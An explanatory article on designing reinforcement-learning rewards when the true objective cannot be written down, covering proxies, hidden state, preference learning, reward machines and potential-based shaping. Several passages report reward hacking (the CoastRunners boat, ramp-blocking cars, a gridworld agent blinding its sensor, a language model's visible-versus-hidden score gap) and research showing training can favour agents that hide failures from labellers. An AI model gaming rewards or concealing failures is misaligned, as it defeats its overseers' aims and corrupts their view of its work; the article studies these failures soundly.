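# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning when the exact reward cannot be specified

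## What it means to be unable to write down the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (where it is and what is around it), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Then the state changes and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries different actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards those that bring more reward.

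The reward function computes the reward, a number, from the state, the action and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. The agent learns to make the average return as large as possible. Later rewards may count for less, in which case each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

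return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a simulated animal gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it eats and 0 otherwise. It walks for two steps and then eats for two. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. With γ = 0.5, its return is only 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If the animal could instead eat a scrap worth 0.5 immediately and get nothing afterwards, it would do better to walk when γ = 0.9 and to take the scrap when γ = 0.5.

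All of this takes the reward function as given. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the states, the actions and the way one state leads to another come with the environment, but the designer has to supply the reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most work reports results on benchmarks with ready-made rewards, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure already exists.

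Designers can always write down some reward formula, but it may not match the true objective, meaning what they want, whether or not anyone can write it down. They can often recognise good behaviour but not write the formula for it, for three different reasons. They may be able to judge a trade-off but not put numbers on it. They may be unable to measure the quantity that matters. Or they may fail to foresee what an agent will do with the formula they chose.

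### Trade-offs that people can judge but not quantify

Driving illustrates the trade-off problem. Knox and colleagues list what a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. These come in different units, and designers usually multiply each by a weight and add them up, but no principle determines the weights.

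Even one item on the list can be hard to express as a formula. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route that the car covers. A car that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, and most commuters would probably agree, but the formula cannot express this preference.

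Comfort is even harder to specify. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no established standard for comfort in a driving reward, and nine of the publications it examined left comfort out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Designers who include comfort have to choose a weight for it. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a weight of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. Changing the weights made little difference to its benchmark results, but the benchmark score is itself a fixed formula, so it cannot be used to determine which balance a passenger would choose.

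There may be no single balance to find. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates three passengers. Alice's satisfaction equals the car's speed. Bob's rises with speed, but he loses 2 points for each unit of forward acceleration or braking, 3 for each unit of sideways acceleration and 4 for each point of motion sickness on a ten-point scale. Zoey enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 on that scale, when her score drops to −1,000 or lower. No weighted sum of smooth terms can reproduce that sudden drop, and a car with weights that suit Alice could make Zoey ill. The formulas for these passengers are known only because the researchers invented them. With real passengers, the objective behind the preferences is unknown, as *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) acknowledges.

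Some exchange rates do exist. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and Knox and colleagues suggest pricing other outcomes by what people would pay for them. That might work for fuel and delays, but it looks less promising for a passenger's fright when the driver brakes later than the passenger would have liked. However, a passenger can take two rides and say which was better, and that comparison is usable information.

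### Quantities that nobody can measure

In a hospital, the aim of treatment may be clear even when progress towards it cannot be measured directly. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the aim is for the patient to recover, and doctors must decide hour by hour how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) models the patient's true physiological state as unobservable. The agent sees only occasional vital signs and laboratory results, and these become outdated. A normal heart rate from twelve hours ago is poor evidence that the patient is stable now.

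Designers therefore often base the reward on an outcome that hospitals do record, such as death. One common scheme gives +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −100 if not, and no reward before then. This reward is unambiguous, but it arrives only at the end and gives every survivor the same score. By contrast, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used a five-point scale that gives a 3 to a patient who survives with severe unresolved complications and a 5 to one who recovers with minimal lasting damage.

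The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) notes that when deaths are counted over a period as long as 90 days, the result also depends on influences outside the hospital, such as a patient's economic circumstances, and doesn't reflect the patient's comfort. It also warns that a badly aligned reward can favour discharging patients before it is safe. A designer who knew exactly how to weigh comfort against survival could still be unable to specify the reward, because no instrument measures how the patient is really doing.

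### Exploits that nobody foresaw

Rewarding a quantity that an instrument does report can encourage the wrong actions. Xu and colleagues consider a rule that gives +1 whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80. They expect it to go wrong because it encourages any action that directly raises blood pressure, when the designer wanted the patient to get better.

In the best-known example of this failure, the reward was easy to measure but did not match the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three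 targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Anyone can see whether a boat has finished a race, so the researchers could have stated the goal. Instead, they chose a convenient stand-in and did not anticipate what the boat would do in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, which gives extra reward along the way to speed up learning. In its account, the reward for targets made going in circles the best policy instead of finishing the course.

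Simulated traffic provides another example. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed seems a sensible thing to reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), optimising it led autonomous cars to block the on-ramps of a highway. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the highway flowed freely, even though the cars on the ramps stopped completely. The correlation between higher average speed and shorter journeys no longer held for the way the trained cars drove.

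A single project can have all of these difficulties at once, as medical projects usually do. Identifying which ones are present still helps, because their remedies differ. Asking passengers to compare rides helps with an unknown trade-off, and a better sensor helps with a hidden quantity, but neither would have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

### A small test case: Hungry Thirsty

To study bad rewards carefully, researchers need a task whose true objective they know, so they can check what the agent achieved. Hungry Thirsty is such a task. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it on a 6 × 6 grid, with an agent that lived for 75,000 steps. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) shortened each run to 200 steps and added a 4 × 4 grid.

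A simulated animal lives on the grid. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. The locations of the food and water vary between animals but stay fixed for each animal's lifetime. At each step the animal can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Eating works only at the food, and only when the animal is not thirsty. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the animal is not hungry.

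Thirst matters only because a thirsty animal cannot eat. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and to go to the food and eat otherwise. This works less well the farther apart the food and water are. In the worst arrangement of the small grid, they are 9 steps apart, and the animal can still eat when it reaches the food on only about 39 per cent of its trips (0.9⁹). In the worst arrangement of the large grid, they are 16 steps apart, and the figure is about 19 per cent.

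Booth and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on hunger and thirst, which leaves four numbers to choose. They write them as [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true objective in this notation is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives one point for every step without hunger. It is not necessarily the best reward to learn from. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on their version, and the best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry animal a slightly lower reward when it is also thirsty.

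### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for the true objective. The boat's score, the average speed of traffic and the +1 for blood pressure are all proxies. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that damage it.

In Hungry Thirsty, a small mistake in the reward can be enough to produce the wrong behavior. Suppose a designer reasons that being both hungry and thirsty is the only really bad condition, and so chooses [0, 1, 1, 1]. The animal's best policy is then to walk to the water and stay there drinking, since it collects reward on most steps without ever eating. Booth and colleagues excluded every reward function of this type, with b at least as large as both c and d, before their experiments.

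*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are not hackable. If it counts only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2.

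The robot's proxy can omit one room without being hackable because the robot chooses from a short list of fixed plans. Once policies may also act at random, with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This standard is very strict, since a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training never reaches it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise argues that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or harmful.

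*Correlated Proxies* has a more practical test, which compares the new policy with a known one, such as typical human driving. If optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the known policy achieves, the outcome counts as reward hacking. The cars on the on-ramps are reward hacking by this test. The harm also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output that scores above the truly best one can lead to reward hacking, while a bad output with a middling score may only slow training down, because the policy stays near it for a while.

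### The designer's options

A designer who cannot write the exact reward can write an approximate one by hand, though 53 per cent of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study chose rewards that failed to encode even the simple Hungry Thirsty task. The designer can also learn the reward by asking people which of two trajectories is better and fitting a reward model, usually a neural network, to their answers. The fitting most often uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in return between two trajectories into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. A third option is to have a language model write the reward function as code, as in Xu and colleagues' system, or grade the agent's behaviour itself. These methods can be combined. Tan and colleagues had a language model score hospital discharge summaries, turned the scores into comparisons between patients, and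 trained a reward model on the comparisons.

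## Rewards that depend on states nobody observes directly

The designer must first decide which quantities the reward must depend on, such as hunger for the simulated animal, or parcels delivered and remaining battery charge for a delivery robot. The designer also has to know who or what has access to each quantity. The agent may need it to choose an action, and the reward code needs it to compute the reward. If the reward will come from human or machine judgements, the labeller (the person or model that judges which of two trajectories is better) needs it too.

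The reward code and the agent can need different information. In Hungry Thirsty, the animal needs to sense thirst even though the reward code can ignore it. Otherwise, the animal would sometimes fail to eat while standing at the food and couldn't tell why from its observations.

### States that an instrument measures

Suppose the robot has an accurate battery gauge. The designer can include the reading in the state and write a reward such as +1 for each parcel and −5 for each step below 10 per cent charge. Both the robot and the reward code should receive the reading. If only the reward code has it, the robot cannot tell when a penalty is coming and can learn at best a rough habit, such as charging every hundred steps. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty and the set point, the value at which the charge should stay, but no information is missing.

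### States that the agent must estimate from sensors

Often the sensors give only a clue about the state. Suppose the animal cannot feel thirst directly but has a dry-mouth sensor, which fires with probability 0.8 if the animal is thirsty and 0.2 if it is not. As before, the animal has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It switches the sensor on for the first time, and the sensor fires.

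The probability that the animal is thirsty depends on when it last drank. One step after drinking, the probability is 0.1 before the sensor reading, and the reading raises it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Ten steps after drinking, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, before the reading and about 0.88 after it. If the reward is −1 when the animal is thirsty and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is about −0.31 in the first case and −0.88 in the second. A reward function that depends only on the sensor reading must assign both cases the same reward.

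Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe the general method. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action it predicts how the state will have changed, and then it reweights the prediction by how well each state explains the new reading. The reward is the average over the belief:

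r(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a), summed over all states s

The belief is only as accurate as the model that produces it. An agent that has learned the wrong rate of thirst will compute the wrong beliefs, and a reward model trained on those beliefs will also be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci separate this error from the error caused by having too few comparisons, because more comparisons reduce only the second.

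They also prove that the average error in the belief stays bounded if (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) is less than 1. Here κ₁ measures how much the next-state probabilities from different states overlap, and κ₂ measures the same for the sensor readings. Large overlaps keep old mistakes from building up. In the thirst example, κ₁ is 0.1, because a thirsty animal stays thirsty until it drinks, and κ₂ is 0.4. The product is 2.52, so the theorem does not cover even this small example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the animal's estimates might still be good.

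### States that exist only in the history of the run

Some rewards depend on what happened earlier. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a task called Key, in which an agent earns reward for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The state records only the agent's position, so two agents in the same place can deserve different rewards.

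The remedy is to give the reward a memory, h, which a fixed rule δ updates at every step:

h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t))

reward at step t = R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1))

In Key, h starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays at 1. The reward equals h inside the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere. The reward uses the updated memory, h(t+1), so a change in h affects the reward on the same step.

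Hunger in Hungry Thirsty also works like this, since it records only whether the animal ate on the previous step. But thirst arrives by chance, so the animal cannot determine it from a record of its movements and has to sense or estimate it.

Giving the agent its whole history spares the designer from choosing a memory, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With the animal's six actions, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten actions. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a learner treats every history as a separate state, the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The paper's methods for modelling the hidden part of the reward avoid this growth.

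### Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered defining a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward can express.

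One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. To see the difficulty, suppose an animal alternates between two sites whatever it does, and can eat or drink at each. The designer wants it to eat at one site and drink at the other, but does not care which site is used for which. Let e₁ and d₁ be the rewards for eating and drinking at the first site, and e₂ and d₂ those at the second.

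| Policy | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | e₁ + d₂ | Yes |
| Drink, then eat | d₁ + e₂ | Yes |
| Always eat | e₁ + e₂ | No |
| Always drink | d₁ + d₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to e₁ + e₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not help, because it weights each site the same way for all four policies. A memory of the last action solves the problem, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the animal does something different from what it did at the previous site.

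Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the environment. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward, so such failures are not confined to contrived cases. However, the algorithm needs a full description of both the environment and the task, and a designer who can only recognise good behaviour when it appears does not have a full description of the task.

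### Reward machines

If the relevant history consists of a few clear events, a designer can write the memory as a reward machine. This is a small set of memory states, with rules for which events move the machine from one state to another and what reward each move brings. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the example of an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office:

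| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Agent reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Agent reaches the office | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves this simplified machine in the same state and brings no reward. The agent observes the memory state and its own position, which together contain everything the reward depends on, so standard learning algorithms work without modification. People can also read and check the machine more easily than a neural network.

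The machine needs a detector for the events. Early work assumed that the detector was perfect and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) recounts, that the user supplied the machine. Later methods learned the machine from the agent's runs, but a detector that reports coffee when there was none can make them learn the wrong machine. Parac and colleagues instead treat each sensor output as evidence that an event may have occurred. Their system looks for a simple machine that fits the more certain runs, and searches again when a new run probably does not fit. It performed about as well as systems with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as memory.

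Other researchers are trying to remove the hand-written detector. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines machines that work directly on the environment's states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case where both the machine and the meaning of its events are unknown.

### Learning the memory from scores for whole runs

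Sometimes the designer cannot name the events that the reward depends on. For example, a judge can score a gymnastics routine without being able to define exactly where one manoeuvre ends and the next begins. For cases like this, Early and colleagues trained neural networks to infer both the memory and the reward from a single score for each trajectory.

The reward model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a trajectory one step at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers, which serve as the unobserved state h. It predicts a reward at every step, and training adjusts it until the predicted rewards add up to the trajectory's score. Training uses no labels for the rewards at individual steps or for what information h should contain.

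There were four tasks besides Key. In Timer, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the treasure slides from side to side. In Charger, the treasure gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. In a version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft game, the craft must land, spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover.

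For each of the four simpler tasks, the training set contained 5,000 runs of 100 random actions, selected to give a wide range of outcomes. Lunar Lander had 9,762 runs. The results for Key show how much the memory matters. The numbers are mean squared errors on runs that the networks had not seen:

| Network | Error in the return | Error in each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
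| LSTM that predicts only the return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current state also fed to the output layers | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM trained to predict only the return was the most accurate on returns but predicted individual rewards poorly, which are what an agent learns from. The last network in the table was the best on average across the five tasks.

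Early and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and included the learned memory in the agents' state. Agents with the best network came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and true memory, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, only agents with this network reliably learned to hover. Agents that received the true reward but no memory did poorly, so a correct reward is not enough if it depends on something the agent cannot see.

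The experiments had some help that a real project might not have. A program computed the exact score for each run. The best network usually remained more accurate than the memoryless network with perfect scores until the researchers had swapped at least 30 per cent of the scores between runs. But people find it easier to compare two runs than to give an exact score, and the experiments did not test comparisons. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the memory. The method also assumes that the hidden quantity affects only the reward. The charge in Charger fits this assumption, but the charge in a real battery does not, because a robot with a flat battery stops moving.

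### When the labeller cannot see the battery gauge

Suppose a designer shows labellers two clips of a robot. In one it goes to its charger, and in the other it carries on delivering parcels. Labellers who could see the battery gauge would choose the charging clip 90 per cent of the time when the battery is low and 10 per cent of the time when it is high. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the return from charging minus the return from delivering is about +2.2 when the battery is low and −2.2 when it is high.

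When the gauge is hidden, clips with low and high batteries look alike. If the two cases are equally common, a labeller who knows this has to average them. The average difference is zero, so charging wins 50 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels assigns the same reward to charging and delivering. Any small penalty, such as one for the detour to the charger, will then decide what the robot does, and it may never charge. Collecting more labels would only make the 50 per cent estimate more precise.

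The labels also split evenly if the labellers can see the gauge but the reward model does not receive the reading, because half the labels come from each case. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing variable hidden context. They prove that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by how often they win, averaged over the hidden context, regardless of how much better each winner was.

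That can lead to a worse mistake than indifference. Suppose the battery is low in 20 per cent of cases. Charging is then worth 100 points more than delivering, and in all other cases it is worth 1 point less. On average, charging is better by 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2 points. But if every labeller can see the gauge and always picks the better option, they choose delivering in 80 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to give delivering the higher reward.

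Training can also reward concealment when labellers see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case, with labellers who judge each run by what they believe took place. Standard training then favours the policy whose runs look best to the labeller. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is not the best one, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways: it makes its results look better than they are, or it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. An agent that can hide the signs of a failure may get better labels by hiding them than by admitting the failure.

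### Putting the missing state back

The simplest fix is to show the gauge to the labeller and give the same reading to the reward model. Both steps are needed for the reward model to learn that charging is better at 10 per cent charge and worse at 90.

If the old clips have no gauge readings, the designer can state a battery level in the question: "Suppose the battery is at 10 per cent. Which run is better?" The designer stores that level with the answer, so the labels no longer mix the two cases. The robot still needs a working gauge, because the reward model uses the reading as an input while the robot is learning.

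When there is no reading of the hidden variable, the remaining option is to model it. Lang and colleagues show that if the designer knows what the labeller believes after seeing each run, the labels sometimes determine the true return up to a constant, which is enough for training. In other cases the labels leave an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. This happens with the battery if the labeller gets no clue about the charge. Labels at 50 per cent fit differences of +2.2 and −2.2, +10 and −10, or zero in both cases equally well.

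A designer may not know that a variable is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign of hidden context. They tested this on chatbot data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict even though the data didn't show the reward model which criterion each labeller had used.

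Sometimes the hidden state is the labeller's. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a reader who becomes amused or frustrated while reading a chatbot's answer, which affects the rating. Their framework treats this mood as a memory that the text updates, and includes reward machines as a special case. However, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers, the choice and often the time, but no direct measure of the labeller's state. Researchers can propose a model of the labeller's mood, but they have little data to test it.

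### Rewarding a reading instead of the state

Even when a sensor is accurate, rewarding its reading is different from rewarding the state it measures. An agent can raise the reading by improving the state or by interfering with the sensor, and the reward is the same either way.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and at each step every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent steps onto a square containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every tomato looks watered for as long as it stays there. It therefore earns the maximum reward by staying on that square while the plants dry out. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

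"AI Safety Gridworlds" points out that the task may seem unfair. If the square had turned on a sprinkler that watered all the tomatoes, going there would have been an excellent solution. The reward would have been the same, so the agent cannot learn from it that a sprinkler is good and a bucket is bad.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on a text version of the task without further training. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from false readings, but it was still far below the hidden maximum of about 15. The prompts did not mention tomatoes, the goal or the reward, so GPT-5-mini's gap is weak evidence that it was trying to cheat. The gap does show that a model can end up with misleading readings without training on the reward.

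The safety of a reward based on sensor readings depends on what the agent can do. The forum post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* gives the example of a reward for the number of blue pixels in a camera image. This reward may work as intended if the agent can only find blue objects and look at them, but if the agent can put a blue picture in front of the camera, that will be the better policy. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell whether it is safe from the formula alone.

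One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the tomatoes instead of on what it sees. If its model of the world includes the bucket blocking its view, then after 20 steps under the bucket it should give a plant watered at the start only about a 54 per cent chance of still being watered (0.97²⁰). The reward would therefore fall while the agent stayed there. This works only if the model correctly represents the bucket's effect. Leike and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent also learns about the reward of a state from information it receives in other states. It can then compare several sources and discard a corrupted one.

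### Rewards that read the agent's own processing

Hunger and battery charge are states of the agent's body, but a reward could also depend on the computations by which the agent perceives, predicts and plans. Curiosity rewards, which reward the agent for encountering something new to it, already do this. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that designers should take such rewards more seriously. Most reward functions depend only on actions and the state of the world, and he calls these "behaviorist". A behaviorist penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught, which Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid. A reward that depended on the agent's computations might penalise the intention to deceive even when the lie succeeds. Byrnes believes that human social drives work partly in this way,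 since people can feel pride just by imagining a friend's approval. His argument rests on theory and a contested reading of the brain, and he does not claim to know how to build such a reward for an advanced AI system.

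## Writing the reward by hand

A designer who knows what the reward must depend on, and can measure it, still has to write the formula. In a survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, most often by watching a trained agent and then changing the numbers. A more orderly procedure is to state the outcome, list the attributes that make one outcome better than another, weight them, and only then add any extra reward to help the agent learn.

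### From an outcome to a formula

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible in a day without breaking down. The attributes are the number of parcels delivered on time, the number delivered late, and the number of times the battery runs flat and somebody has to fetch the robot. Time spent charging is not an attribute because it matters only through its effect on these three.

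To set the weights, the designer can take one parcel delivered on time as the unit and ask how many such parcels each of the other attributes is worth. If a late parcel is worth half as much and a flat battery is as bad as losing 20 parcels, then:

return = parcels on time + 0.5 × late parcels − 20 × flat batteries

The designer can then compare whole days, as in one of Knox and colleagues' sanity checks for rewards. A day with 30 parcels on time and one flat battery scores 10, while a day with 12 parcels and no breakdown scores 12. A designer who prefers the first day has set the penalty too high. The formula also gives the thirtieth parcel the same value as the first, unlike rewards based on drives.

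Reward added to help the agent learn should go in a separate function. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the second function freely and still judge the trained agent by the first.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step and positive only when the agent succeeds. It is easy to write and hard to misinterpret, but the agent may learn nothing from it for a long time. If success requires ten particular moves in a row, each chosen from four options, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). A dense reward gives the agent some information on most steps, for example by being positive whenever the agent gets closer to a goal.

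Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two on small navigation tasks. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening crosses a 9 × 9 grid. The agent sees only the squares near it, and stepping into the lava ends the run with no reward. With a sparse reward for reaching the goal, the ten trained agents succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average, and one never learned the task. Late in training, the agents rarely died. When they failed, it was usually because they ran out of time without finding the opening.

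The researchers also tried a simple dense bonus, which rewarded the agent for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with it on two tasks learned to reach the goal, and they went round in loops instead. An agent can step back and forth between two squares and collect the bonus on every approach. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that doing this forever can yield about as much reward as reaching the goal.

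Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this kind of accumulation. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which of two trajectories has the higher return.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for each state, usually higher for more promising states. On every step the agent receives the original reward plus

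F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state and γ is the agent's own discount factor. To see why this is safe, write out the discounted sum of the extra reward over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, and the sum telescopes to

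γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

For example, suppose an animal starts three steps from its food, the run ends when it arrives, and Φ is minus the distance to the food. With γ = 0.9:

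| Distance from the food | Extra reward on each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 forever | 0.3 every time | 3.0 |

The last row is correct, even though the animal receives shaping reward for standing still. Individual steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward.

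The condition on the end of the run matters in practice. Hungry Thirsty stops after 200 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the leftover term is 13 per cent of the final potential (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A designer should either set the potential to zero at the last step or accept a small distortion.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. They traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards of these other kinds.

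The theorem does not promise faster learning, which depends on the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried two potentials on the lava task. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the lava. Each row of the table summarises ten training runs:

| Reward | Average success rate over training | Early episodes that ended in lava | Runs that never learned |
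|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.56 | 22.5% | 1 |
| Sparse plus straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% | 3 |
| Sparse plus shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0 |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the opening. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava and gave no clear benefit. Both potentials were negative away from the goal and zero wherever a run ended, including in the lava, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate bonus. That bonus was about 0.5 halfway to the goal with the straight-line potential, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole run, the extra reward is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent at the start of training hasn't learned what it loses by dying.

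Even a good potential can fail. On an easier task without lava, where agents had a smaller field of view, 3 of the 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 trained with the sparse reward did. The researchers tested one explanation, but it did not account for the failures, and the cause remains unknown.

Researchers still build on the formula. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of runs and uses differences in potential to decide which steps of a long task deserve credit.

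### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They knew the true objective, and the best ten could win a small bonus.

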